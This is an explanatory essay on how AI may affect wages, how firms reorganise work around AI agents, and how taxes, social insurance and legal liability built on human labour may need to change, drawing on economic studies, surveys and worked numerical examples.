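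Some prices may not fall, and then the worker does lose. Suppose land and energy account for 30 per cent of the $40 of goods, and their prices stay the same. The goods now cost $12 for land and energy plus $2.80 for everything else, or $14.80. A wage of $4 buys 27 per cent of them. If land and energy account for only 10 per cent, the wage buys 53 per cent. If they account for 30 per cent and AI companies bid their prices up to double, it buys 15 per cent.

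The cost of AI work would fall from $40 to $4 in one year if it dropped tenfold a year, and in a little over three years if it only halved each year. That cost has to include installing a system, supervising it and correcting its mistakes. Thompson and colleagues cite a computer vision study which estimated that, for tasks machines could already do, employing people would still make sense for decades even if costs halved every year.

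### Slow progress and sudden replacement

AI researcher Andy Jones argues in the essay *Horses*, quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI, Horses, and Chess Masters* (2026), that a machine can improve steadily for decades and then replace someone almost at once, because a buyer compares only the final results. According to Jones, engines improved for 120 years without affecting horses, and then 90 per cent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Jones compares this with chess, where computers gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A grandmaster could expect to win 90 per cent of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90 per cent ten years later.

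Jones's figures make both changes look faster than they were. Farms had 71 per cent fewer horses and mules in 1950 than at the 1918 peak, so the fall after 1930 cannot have been 90 per cent, and town horses had mostly gone by 1925. On the Elo scale, going from winning 90 per cent of games to losing 90 per cent takes about 760 points, which is fifteen years at 50 points a year, and IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion by 1997. But Jones is right that steady progress can produce a sudden reversal. The reversal took about fifteen years in chess, which is a single task, and about thirty years on farms, where horses did many jobs and tractors took them over one at a time. Most people's jobs also involve many tasks, so they are more like the farm horse's work than like chess.

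Restrepo describes two ways pay might adjust to automation. If computing power is scarce, employers automate a task only when a worker's pay reaches the cost of the machine, so pay changes smoothly. If computing power is plentiful but the software doesn't exist yet, pay can drop as soon as a working program appears. The largest drop comes when the last task a worker can do is automated, because workers had been earning extra while only they could do it. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, since some tasks need far more computing power than others.

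### What else has to go wrong

Capable machines are not enough on their own to lower pay everywhere, because the wage in the formula above stays at *A*. Pay could fall if people and machines both need an input that nobody can make more of, such as land. Korinek and Suh add a fixed input *M* to their model. At full automation, pay is then proportional to *M* ÷ (*K* + *L*), raised to the power of that input's share of output. A thousandfold increase in machines and workers combined halves pay if the share is 10 per cent, and cuts it by 87 per cent if the share is 30 per cent. In one of their simulations, with a share of 10 per cent, wages peak after about ten years even though there is always some harder task left for people.

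Trammell thinks scarce natural resources put only weak downward pressure on wages for now, since they take a fairly small share of income. Barnett expects this pressure to prevail eventually, because technology cannot make up for scarce land for ever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Barnett says these are guesses, and the 20-year figure also depends on AI workers multiplying faster than railways and factories did.

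Pay can also fall because investors stop equipping people. A comment under *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes a model with two sectors, one that combines people with tools and one that uses machines alone. As the machine-only sector improves, owners move their capital there and people have less to work with. If tools normally account for a third of output in the human sector, pay grows at 1.5 × (*h* − *r*/3) per cent a year, where *h* and *r* are the yearly percentage gains in the productivity of the human and machine-only sectors. If *r* is 10 and *h* is 1.5, pay falls by about 2.75 per cent a year and halves in 25 years. Pay does not fall if *h* is at least a third of *r*, so tools for people would not have to improve as fast as robots.

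The third possibility is that the things people make get cheaper faster than people can make more of them. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, thinks this happened to horses but is unlikely to happen to people. Even an AI that does everything better is a perfect substitute for human labour only if it is better by the same factor at every task. If one AI system can replace ten software engineers but only two economists, people should do the economics, and more AI then raises what they produce. Even workers with and without degrees are not perfect substitutes for each other.

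Tabarrok says that engines were about a hundred times better than horses at nearly everything, and that horses could not use technology. Neither claim fits the history very well. Early tractors could do most of the field work on grain but less than half of it on row crops, and canal boats had made horses far more productive. Imperfect substitutes and good equipment kept horses in work for longer, but engines still replaced them in the end. Tabarrok's better argument is that people can learn new work, and that the money AI saves will belong to people, who may spend it on things other people make.

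| What lowers the value of the work | Horses | People |
|---|---|---|
| A scarce input | Land that could grow food instead of feed, and farmers' time | Land and energy, if AI companies bid for them |
| Equipment moving elsewhere | Road builders and implement makers began to design for engines | Firms may redesign software and offices for AI agents |
| Cheaper products | Haulage and grain both fell in price | Likely in single trades; across the whole economy, only relative to things that stay scarce |

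The supply of human workers also adjusts differently from the supply of horses. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of Tabarrok's essay, *What about the horses*, estimates that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, and a new AI worker about 20 minutes. Breeders stopped rearing colts when a grown horse was no longer worth the cost, and the smaller supply eventually supported the price of the remaining horses. Parents do not have children as an investment in labour, so a fall in demand for human work would probably lower pay long before it reduced the number of workers.

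### Wants that only people can satisfy

Even if machines could do everything, buyers might still want people to do the work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee call this the strongest reason to expect human work to last. People go to plays and matches to see what other people can do, regulars choose a bar partly for its staff, and good teachers inspire their students. The public also still watches human chess champions, even though computers have played better than anyone for years.

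Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers extends very far. An AI therapist might know a patient perfectly, never get tired and be available at any hour, and few parents would keep a sick child from the best diagnosis because it lacked a human touch. Thompson and colleagues think athletes are different, because human effort is part of what the audience pays for. Both seem right about their own examples, since patients mainly want to be cured.

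In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht (2026) asks how much spending would have to bypass human labour for workers to share the horse's fate. Demand for human labour falls to zero only if no product contains any human work at any stage, including design, transport and sale. Suppose AI takes over 85 per cent of the economy, and 30 per cent of spending on the rest pays for human work. Wages would then make up 4.5 per cent of income (0.15 × 0.30). If they make up about two thirds today, output would have to grow about fifteenfold for workers to earn as much in total as they do now. That would take 16 years at the 18 per cent annual growth in Korinek and Suh's full-automation scenario, and more than 130 years at 2 per cent.

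The 4.5 per cent figure depends on the assumption that 15 per cent of spending stays with people. Zero is also the wrong test of whether workers are in the horse's position, because Americans still keep millions of horses, nearly all for recreation.

Albrecht's evidence that people will keep spending money on human work is stronger than the arithmetic. As countries get richer, people spend more on services, which contain a lot of human work. One study that Albrecht cites attributes over 75 per cent of this shift to higher incomes rather than price changes. In experiments, making an artwork exclusive raised its value by 44 per cent if a person had made it and by 21 per cent if AI had. Albrecht notes that the American industries that buy the most software pay 67 per cent of their value added to workers, compared with 55 per cent in those that buy the least. That evidence is weaker, because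 most software so far has been a tool that someone operates.

Albrecht also presents a counterargument from Trammell, who expects human services to lose ground slowly as AI offers more alternatives. Original Coca-Cola similarly fell from half of the American soda market to below 20 per cent as new drinks appeared, although many people still liked it. People also have limited time, and an evening spent at a concert can't be spent on something AI has made more entertaining. Korinek and Suh add that societies could reserve some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. If enough jobs are reserved, wages in their model keep growing even when machines could do everything.

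### Owning the machines

Unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace their labour and vote on who should have those machines. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider this a critical difference, and add that people can also revolt. This difference does not protect any of the wages discussed above, but a person whose work no longer pays can still live on dividends or on taxes that others pay. The replacement claim could therefore be true of human labour without people sharing the horse's fate. Ownership alone would protect few people, and most would depend on their votes, because the poorest half of the population in every known society has owned almost nothing, generally little more than 5 per cent of total wealth, as the economist Thomas Piketty found.

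## How far firms have reorganised work around AI

By late 2026 AI agents could do a large part of many office jobs, but most firms had changed little about how they worked. Economists and technologists disagree about how much firms must change to benefit from agents. Some predict that firms will benefit only after they rebuild their procedures around agents, as factory owners did for the electric motor. Others predict that a firm can use an agent as a drop-in worker and change very little else, because an agent, unlike a motor or a tractor, can adapt to an existing workplace. The best experiment suggests that firms gain more when they look for new ways of working, but it covered only start-ups.

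### The farmer of 1885

Kevin Bryan (2025), an economist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* that the gains from AI will come slowly, and he illustrates this with a farmer in 1885. Thomas Edison's power station in New York has been running for three years, and Daimler and Benz are about to announce their motor vehicles. The farmer can foresee an electric lamp in the kitchen and a quicker trip to market, but neither mattered much for farming. The big gains came from the tractor and the electric water pump, and thirty years later the farmer would still not have had most of them. Besides a tractor that suited their crops, farmers needed local dealers who stocked its implements, larger farms, silos and rail spurs for the extra grain, and skilled mechanics in place of skilled scythemen.

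Bryan expects AI agents to follow the same course because their most valuable uses are architectural in Henderson and Clark's sense, meaning that they require a new arrangement of familiar parts. An office worker can try a chatbot without asking anyone, but an agent that negotiates purchases for a car maker faces five obstacles, which Bryan ranks from easiest to hardest. First, the firm has to explain the task to the agent. Second, it has to make sure the agent tries to do it. Third, the agent has to succeed even when dealing with people and other agents who have their own aims. Fourth, it needs information that colleagues may prefer to keep to themselves, such as how much time a new part really saves on the shop floor. Fifth, suppliers, customers and regulators have to let it act.

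Only the first two of Bryan's obstacles are mainly technical, so better models will not remove the other three. But a newly hired human buyer faces the same three, and firms have routine ways around them, such as a company email address, a spending limit and a manager. If an agent can work under those arrangements, these obstacles are smaller than they seem. The main exception is legal responsibility, which firms cannot settle by themselves.

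### Augmentation, automation and reconstruction

In *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026) divide the use of AI into three stages. In augmentation, AI helps with single tasks, such as fixing a bug. In automation, AI writes and tests whole pieces of software, but the company keeps its queues, approvals and meetings. In reconstruction, agents plan, write and revise the software from start to finish, while people decide what to build and edit the result.

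The gains from augmentation are limited because a faster draft still has to wait for the same approval. Suppose an insurance claim takes ten days to settle, with one day of work and nine of waiting. An AI system that does all the work instantly shortens the process by only 10 per cent. Halving the waiting shortens it by 45 per cent, but the insurer has to change who approves what.

*Guiding the AI disruption to the Good Place*, a talk for Microsoft by Lara and Rothschild, places most current gains in augmentation and the early part of automation. Rothschild and colleagues give four reasons why firms stop there. People do not yet trust agents with real authority. Firms' data are often too messy for machines to act on, and their systems are built for a person reading a screen and filling in a form. Managers also have quarterly targets, which favour small improvements to what they already do.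 Large firms can afford to rebuild but have little wish to disrupt themselves, while new firms are willing but lack the money. Rothschild and colleagues think a rival with a rebuilt process will eventually force the others to follow.

The researchers all work at Microsoft Research, whose parent company sells AI agents, and their examples mostly illustrate the idea without measuring it. They treat reconstruction as a matter of time, but a firm could stay at automation for good if that cut costs enough and no rival did much better. Their scheme still helps in judging the evidence because it separates using AI a lot from changing how work is organised.

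### When AI does several steps in a row

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail why the arrangement of work should matter. Nicole Immorlica and Brendan Lucier co-wrote both this and the three-stage paper, so the two papers are not independent.

Demirer and colleagues model a job as a sequence of necessary steps. A data scientist might define a question, find data, build an analysis, draft a report and present it. A person can do a step by hand, or ask AI to do it and check the result. If asking and checking together take *t* minutes and AI succeeds with probability *q*, the step takes 1/*q* attempts and *t*/*q* minutes on average. AI can also do several steps in a row, called a chain, while the person checks only the last one. A chain takes the time needed to check the last step divided by the probability that every step succeeds.

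Their main example has three steps, and the table treats the units as minutes.

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt, including the check | Chance that AI succeeds | Average time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm considers each step separately, a person should do steps 1 and 2 and AI should do step 3, which takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps in a chain, they all succeed 26 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), so the person needs about 3.9 attempts. Each attempt takes 4 minutes to request and check, or 15.6 minutes in total. The firm should therefore give step 2 to AI, even though a person does that step in about half the time. Stopping for a person to do step 2 would also require someone to do or check step 1, which is the slow part.

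The result assumes that checking the last step reveals any earlier mistake and takes no longer than usual. But someone who reads a well-written report may not notice that the AI used last year's data. In the example, the chain still beats the separate steps until each attempt takes about 9 minutes to request and check, instead of 4. The advantage disappears if the person has to redo the analysis to be sure of it.

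The order of the steps matters too. Suppose a job has four steps, two of which suit AI fairly well. Each of these takes 8 minutes by hand, or 6 minutes to request from AI and check, and AI succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The other two suit AI badly. Each takes 6 minutes by hand, or 3.5 minutes to request and check, and AI succeeds 30 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of step alternate, AI is not worth using and the job takes 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are adjacent, AI can do both with one request and one check, and the job takes 24.2 minutes. A manager who counts the tasks that AI can do would rate the two jobs as equally exposed.

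Improvements in AI can also bring little benefit at first and then a lot. Demirer and colleagues model a job with one hard step and one easy step, with AI quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Below 0.5 the firm uses no AI and the job takes 14 minutes. From 0.5 to about 0.92 AI does only the easy step, and the time falls slowly to 10.3 minutes. Above 0.92 chaining both steps is faster, and the time falls to 4 minutes as quality approaches 1. They offer this as a cause of the J-curve within a single job, where firms would see little return until AI became reliable enough to justify reorganising the work.

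Over a longer period, a firm can also change which tasks belong to which job. For example, a university pays a professor for skilled work, but the professor also wipes the board. Suppose the professor earns $90 an hour, a cleaner earns $18, and wiping the board takes five minutes. Having the cleaner do it would save $6. But if the professor needs six minutes to find and brief the cleaner, the handover costs $9, so the professor wipes the board. AI could make handovers cheaper, which favours narrower jobs. It could also take over the skilled part of a job and so lower the wage, which would make it cheaper to leave the chores with the same worker. The model therefore does not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

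Demirer and colleagues tested the idea by combining records of which tasks people give to Anthropic's model Claude with lists of the steps in business processes, in the order practitioners do them. AI did neighbouring steps far more often than would happen by chance. People were more likely to give AI a particular kind of step if AI also did the steps beside it. Where suitable steps were scattered, AI did a smaller share of the work. Most occupations have no record of the order of steps, so the researchers had a language model generate one, and the results held up when they varied the method. The evidence fits the idea but is only a correlation, and neighbouring steps may go to AI together because one enthusiastic employee does both.

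### The case for the drop-in worker

Cars could not adapt to rutted tracks, and the first tractors could not adapt to cornfields. An AI agent can read the procedures manual, use the same software as its colleagues and ask them what to do next. As the Cosmos Institute essay concedes, most jobs in the information economy already consist of making computers do things, and developers now train models to work in ordinary human settings. If AI can adapt to existing workplaces, firms have less need to reorganise around it.

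The dynamo story also understates what a firm can gain without reorganising. When the Taftville mill put motors in its basement, it could save only on energy, a very small part of its costs, whereas a drop-in worker saves on wages. If wages are 60 per cent of an accountancy firm's costs, and agents take over a third of the work at a tenth of the price, total costs fall by 18 per cent with no other changes. A saving of that size could satisfy managers for years.

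Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama. The council has a staff of about 35 who write reports and briefings. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did when he was chair. Junior staff mostly analyse data, write up the results and email them to whoever needs them. Furman held such a post in the 1990s and thinks AI could do 95 per cent of that job under the direction of senior economists. The chair's job is safer, because it consists largely of meetings, speeches and testimony to Congress.

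In Furman's account, the kind of work staff do matters more than their seniority. The National Economic Council, another group of White House advisers, hires similar people, but its junior staff run meetings and build coalitions, so AI threatens them less. Nobody has tried running the Council of Economic Advisers with ten people, and Furman reports that many former colleagues reacted badly to the suggestion. But the estimate deserves more weight than most guesses about other people's jobs, because Furman made it after running the organisation and building an AI system that produces economics papers in two to ten hours.

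The main objection to the drop-in worker is that much of what a good employee knows is not written down. The Cosmos Institute essay takes this point from the philosopher Michael Polanyi and compares the new agent to a central planner who lacks local knowledge. Employees also do many things that are not in their job descriptions. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, and that the country has a shortage of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists check patients' histories, judge urgency and sign reports. An ageing population explains part of the demand, so the example does not show that AI created work for radiologists,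 but it does show that a machine can take over a job's best-known task without eliminating the job.

### Many users and few redesigned workplaces

Surveys of AI use give very different figures, mainly because they count different things. The US Census Bureau counts workplaces, and *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) includes its latest results. The polling company Gallup counts employees, both in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) and in a joint study summarised in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026). *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), from the consulting firm McKinsey, surveyed people about their organisations. The trade publication ITPro reports that survey's figure on earnings.

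| Measure, 2026 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US workplaces that use AI in any business function | 25% | Lichtenberg |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Kemp |
| US employees who use it at least weekly | 28% | Chalfant |
| US employees who use it daily | 16% | Kemp |
| Large organisations that are scaling up AI agents | 40% (27% in 2025) | Tinkoff and colleagues |
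| Smaller organisations that are scaling up AI agents | 22% (22% in 2025) | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Organisations that report some effect on earnings | 37% (37% in 2025) | ITPro |

The Census adoption figure is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier, and another 28.2 per cent of workplaces expect to use AI within the next six months. Adoption is above 60 per cent in computing and publishing. Growth has slowed among workplaces with fewer than ten employees.

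Few firms have changed how they work. Frequent AI users told Gallup that they spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in how much they collaborate. Rebuilding a process around agents would change who works with whom, so this looks much more like augmentation than reconstruction. Agents are also less common than the 40 per cent figure suggests. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* breaks McKinsey's results down by department and reports that only 12 per cent of respondents were scaling agents in IT, 10 per cent in software engineering and 3 per cent in manufacturing.

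The McKinsey survey is weak evidence on profits. Its 1,719 responses, collected online in May and June 2026, are managers' impressions, not accounts. Gains could also have grown at firms that already had some, even though the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent. Still, large organisations' use of agents grew by half in a year without raising that share, as one would expect if most firms were adding agents to old procedures.

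### Experiments with the same tools

A firm can gain something from AI without reorganising. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three field experiments with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. The companies gave a random selection of developers an AI assistant that suggests code as they type. Those developers completed about 26 per cent more tasks, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 6 to 46 per cent. The companies did not redesign the work, and the assistant was far simpler than the agents of 2026.

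That result does not show how much more the companies would have gained by reorganising. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports the best test of this, an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. All of them received similar AI tools and technical training. A randomly chosen group also learned how other firms had reorganised production around AI, which led them to look for uses in more parts of their business.

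The firms that received this information found 44 per cent more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12 per cent more tasks, were 18 per cent more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Both groups had the same tools, so the difference came from knowing where to use them. This is close to the comparison of two insurers that would support the reorganisation claim, and it is stronger evidence than most of the historical record because the information was assigned to firms at random.

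The size of the effect is less certain, because most of the extra revenue came from the top tenth of firms and a few successes therefore have a large influence on the average. Start-ups also have few old procedures to dismantle, whereas an insurer with 20,000 employees and software from the 1990s might learn the same things and be unable to act on them.

In the experiment, the more successful firms did not want to hire more people than the others, and they sought 39.5 per cent less outside investment. Growing firms usually need more workers and more investment. If start-ups generally grow this way, firms that reorganise will raise output without creating many jobs.

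Kim and Koning's *AI-Native Firms* (2026) compares new firms built around AI with other American start-ups of the same age and industry. According to the abstract, reproduced on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the AI-native firms are 25 per cent smaller and their hierarchies are flatter by half a level of seniority. Their share of engineers is 13 per cent greater, while their shares of managers and entry-level workers are each about 15 per cent lower. Their valuations are similar, so investors value them more highly per employee. That could reflect higher productivity or just enthusiasm for AI. Kim and Koning also find that the firms stay small mainly by building AI into what they sell, and less by giving staff AI tools.

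Established firms may become less productive before they gain from AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census data from 2017 and 2021 to study American manufacturers that adopted industrial AI, such as systems that inspect parts. Productivity fell at first and rose later, and older firms lost more than young ones. Measurement problems alone do not explain the fall, since half-finished goods piled up and firms bought robots and cut staff. This was a real dip in productivity, similar in shape to the J-curve, but the study covers an earlier kind of AI in factories. In lecture notes from March 2026, the labour economist David Autor answered the question of whether adopting AI requires organisational change with "We know almost nothing about this so far" (*LAIbor Economics*).

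### Fewer jobs for the youngest workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known study of AI and employment, uses payroll records from ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could help with or do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent.

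Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent. The gap among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than more dismissals. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people use it mainly as an aid.

People who already have jobs have mostly kept them as firms adopt AI, while newcomers are losing out. When telephone operating was automated, by contrast, the women already in the trade were hurt most. The AI pattern fits a version of the drop-in worker in which an experienced employee uses AI to do what a junior used to do, and the firm leaves the junior post unfilled. This requires almost no reorganisation, but it removes the work through which juniors learned to be seniors.

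Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the divergence between the occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar education levels, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. But it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, so the usual alternative explanations do not fully explain it.

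Other studies find much smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. AI chatbots saved users about 3 per cent of their working time on average. Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had not changed earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and the data rule out average effects larger than about 1 per cent. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied earlier kinds of AI in American firms from 2010 to 2023. Demand fell for workers whose tasks AI could do, but firms that used AI grew and hired, so the overall effect on employment was small.

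These findings conflict less than they seem to. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people who already had jobs, and experienced workers in the American data are also doing fine. The Danish data end in 2024, when most people used chatbots and few used agents. Denmark might also differ from the United States, though it is not obvious in which direction.

*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that American start-ups whose tasks were more exposed to AI cut jobs, mostly junior ones, within two quarters of ChatGPT's release. Those who lost their jobs were unemployed for longer and moved to lower-paid work. But new start-ups hired enough people to leave total employment in the sector unchanged.

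Announced layoffs are a poor guide to how far firms have reorganised work around AI. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. The count misses posts that firms never advertise, which is where the change appears in the Stanford data. It may also include cuts that companies blame on AI but would have made anyway. A separate monthly count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, and AI itself cannot have changed that much in five months. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects firms to keep hiring and firing very little for another year.

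### National productivity

AI has affected the American economy more through construction than through the work it does. Goldman estimates that investment in AI hardware is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, or 2.1 per cent of GDP, and that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs above trend. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, Furman estimates that building data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because most of the money goes on imports. The estimate is about 0.6 per cent with the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices included. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

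A small effect is roughly consistent with the surveys. If AI saved every employee 3 per cent of their time, as it did for the Danish users, and employers put all of that time to good use, output would rise by 3 per cent. But about half of American employees never use AI at work and only 16 per cent use it daily, so the figure would be closer to 1 per cent, spread over several years. That would be hard to see in national statistics. The J-curve may hide some further gain, but the surveys do not suggest that many firms have spent much time redesigning work yet.

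### Software and machine-checked proofs

A few kinds of work have changed much more. Rothschild and colleagues name coding as one of the first areas where elements of reconstruction are appearing, with agents writing and testing code while people choose the problem and edit the result. Ahmed (2026) conducted 20 interviews at video game studios for *Beyond Copy-and-Paste*, a Wharton business school report. Studios that designed their work around AI from the start were outpacing those that experimented at the margins roughly tenfold. Twenty interviews are too few to support so precise a comparison, and the most successful studios were probably the keenest to talk, but the result is in the same direction as that of the experiment with start-ups.

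The clearest case of work reorganised around AI is in mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, the company reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents' job was to write out a known argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. No mathematics department is organised as one person with several dozen assistants, and the arrangement also differs from adding an AI to a human team as a drop-in worker.

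The most important feature of this work is that checking it takes very little time or effort. In the chained-steps model, the time people have for checking limits how much AI can do alone. Suppose a task has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. It gets all 100 right in only 0.6 per cent of attempts. If the agent learns of a mistake only at the end, it needs about 169 attempts, or 16,900 steps. If a computer checks each step as soon as it is done, the agent repeats only the failed steps and needs about 105 in total. Without such a check, someone would have to read every step or accept that the result is almost certainly wrong.

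Lean also makes it easy to divide the work. Once a mathematician has stated an intermediate result in Lean, anyone can prove it without knowing what the rest of the project is for, and anyone else can use it without reading the proof. Handovers take almost no effort, so dozens of agents can work at the same time. Most of Bryan's obstacles don't apply, because no supplier, customer or regulator has to agree before an agent can prove a lemma.

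Mathematicians had spent years building Lean's library of checked results, which both people and agents now use. The library was a complementary investment made before agents could use it, which supports the reorganisation claim. It also means that the 11 days understate how long the change took.

Software shares some of these features. Programs run or fail, companies already keep automatic tests, and programmers have long divided their work into parts with defined connections. But tests catch only the faults somebody thought to test for, so a program can pass them all and still do the wrong thing for its users. People therefore still review much of the code, and the amount they can read limits how much work they can safely hand over to AI.

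Most office work has no equivalent of Lean. An economic briefing with a subtle mistake looks much like a correct one, and its readers may not discover the mistake for years, if ever. A firm can have other agents check the work, but similar models tend to make similar mistakes. Firms can let agents run and discard what they dislike when errors do little harm, as in a first draft of an advertisement. If errors could do serious harm, the number of agents a firm can use depends on how quickly its people can check their work, and the most useful reorganisation may be to make the work easier to check.

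## Reforming or replacing the institutions built on human labour

Governments raise much of their money by taxing wages and spend a good part of it insuring people against losing those wages. Courts settle who pays for a mistake by asking which person made it, or who employed that person. Licensing boards decide who may practise medicine, employers turn beginners into experts by giving them easy work, and unions win better terms by threatening to stop working. If AI agents did much of the work, these arrangements would probably still exist formally, but each would lose something it depends on.

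### Taxes on wages

Suppose labour income is 60 per cent of GDP and the government taxes it at 30 per cent. The other 40 per cent is capital income, such as profits, interest and rent, taxed at 15 per cent. Revenue is 24 per cent of GDP (0.6 × 30 plus 0.4 × 15). If the labour share falls to 40 per cent and tax rates stay the same, revenue falls to 21 per cent (0.4 × 30 plus 0.6 × 15). GDP then has to grow by about 14 per cent (24 ÷ 21 ≈ 1.14) for the government to collect as much money as before.

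| GDP growth while the labour share falls from 60 to 40 per cent | Change in total pay | Change in tax revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −30% | −8% |
| 14% | −24% | none |
| 50% | none | +31% |

The government loses money only if automation adds little to output. In that case total pay has fallen by about a quarter or more, so the government also has more people to support.

Spending can strain public budgets even when revenue holds up, because public services employ many people and their costs rise with wages. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modelled this for the 27 EU countries. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services, and output grows by 12 per cent. If governments expand public services as far as people want, the yearly deficit rises by nearly 1 per cent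 of output, almost entirely because income shifts from wages to more lightly taxed capital. If governments freeze services, the deficit falls by 1.5 per cent of output. Services could grow by 7.3 per cent without widening the deficit, but people would want 11.3 per cent.

These numbers are modest, and a finance ministry could deal with them by ordinary means. But the model leaves out any rise in unemployment, and its main case assumes that the country's residents own the machines. If foreign investors supply the extra capital, the deficit rises even when services stay frozen, because much of the profit leaves the country.

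In the worked example, raising the tax on capital income from 15 to 20 per cent would bring revenue back to 24 per cent of GDP. However far the labour share falls, the rate needed never exceeds 24 per cent, which is less than many people already pay on their wages. Collecting the tax is harder than setting the rate. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that capital crosses borders far more easily than workers do, so countries may have to cooperate to tax it.

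### Social insurance and the first job

Most state pensions and unemployment schemes take contributions from wages and pay people according to their work record. Suppose 100 workers earn $50,000 each and pay 20 per cent of it into a scheme that gives 50 pensioners $20,000 a year. If 20 workers lose their jobs, the rate has to rise to 25 per cent to pay the same pensions. Each remaining worker then takes home less or costs more to employ, which gives employers another reason to automate.

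The rules on who qualifies for benefits have a similar weakness. American workers generally need about ten years of contributions to qualify for a Social Security pension, and unemployment insurance covers only people who have recently had a job. Leicht observes in *AI & Jobs* that these schemes treat being out of work as a temporary break from a working life. A young person who never finds a first job has no work record on which to claim either benefit.

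In the payroll data, the youngest workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had already fallen 19 per cent behind their peers by mid-2026. This matters for training as well as income. Suppose a junior analyst costs a firm $60,000 a year and does routine work worth $45,000, so the firm is in effect paying $15,000 a year to train a senior analyst. If AI can do that routine work for $5,000, the junior's work is worth only $5,000 and the cost of training rises to $55,000. A firm can avoid this cost by hiring seniors its rivals have trained, but if all firms do so, there will eventually be no seniors to hire.

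Governments already subsidise training where employers would provide too little of it. Medicare pays American hospitals to train junior doctors, and since 2017 Britain has charged large employers a levy to pay for apprenticeships. The British levy is 0.5 per cent of the wage bill, so a firm that replaces its beginners with AI pays less towards training. Charging the levy on turnover or value added instead would remove that flaw.

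### Who answers for an agent

When an employee signs a bad contract, the other party can usually hold the employer to it if signing was part of the employee's job. If an AI agent signs it, the law has to find a person to take the employee's place. Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that markets depend on identity rules so familiar that people forget governments had to invent them. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames partly to collect taxes, and modern firms have to register before they can sue or be sued. AI agents had no such system, much as private vehicles had no number plates before the car.

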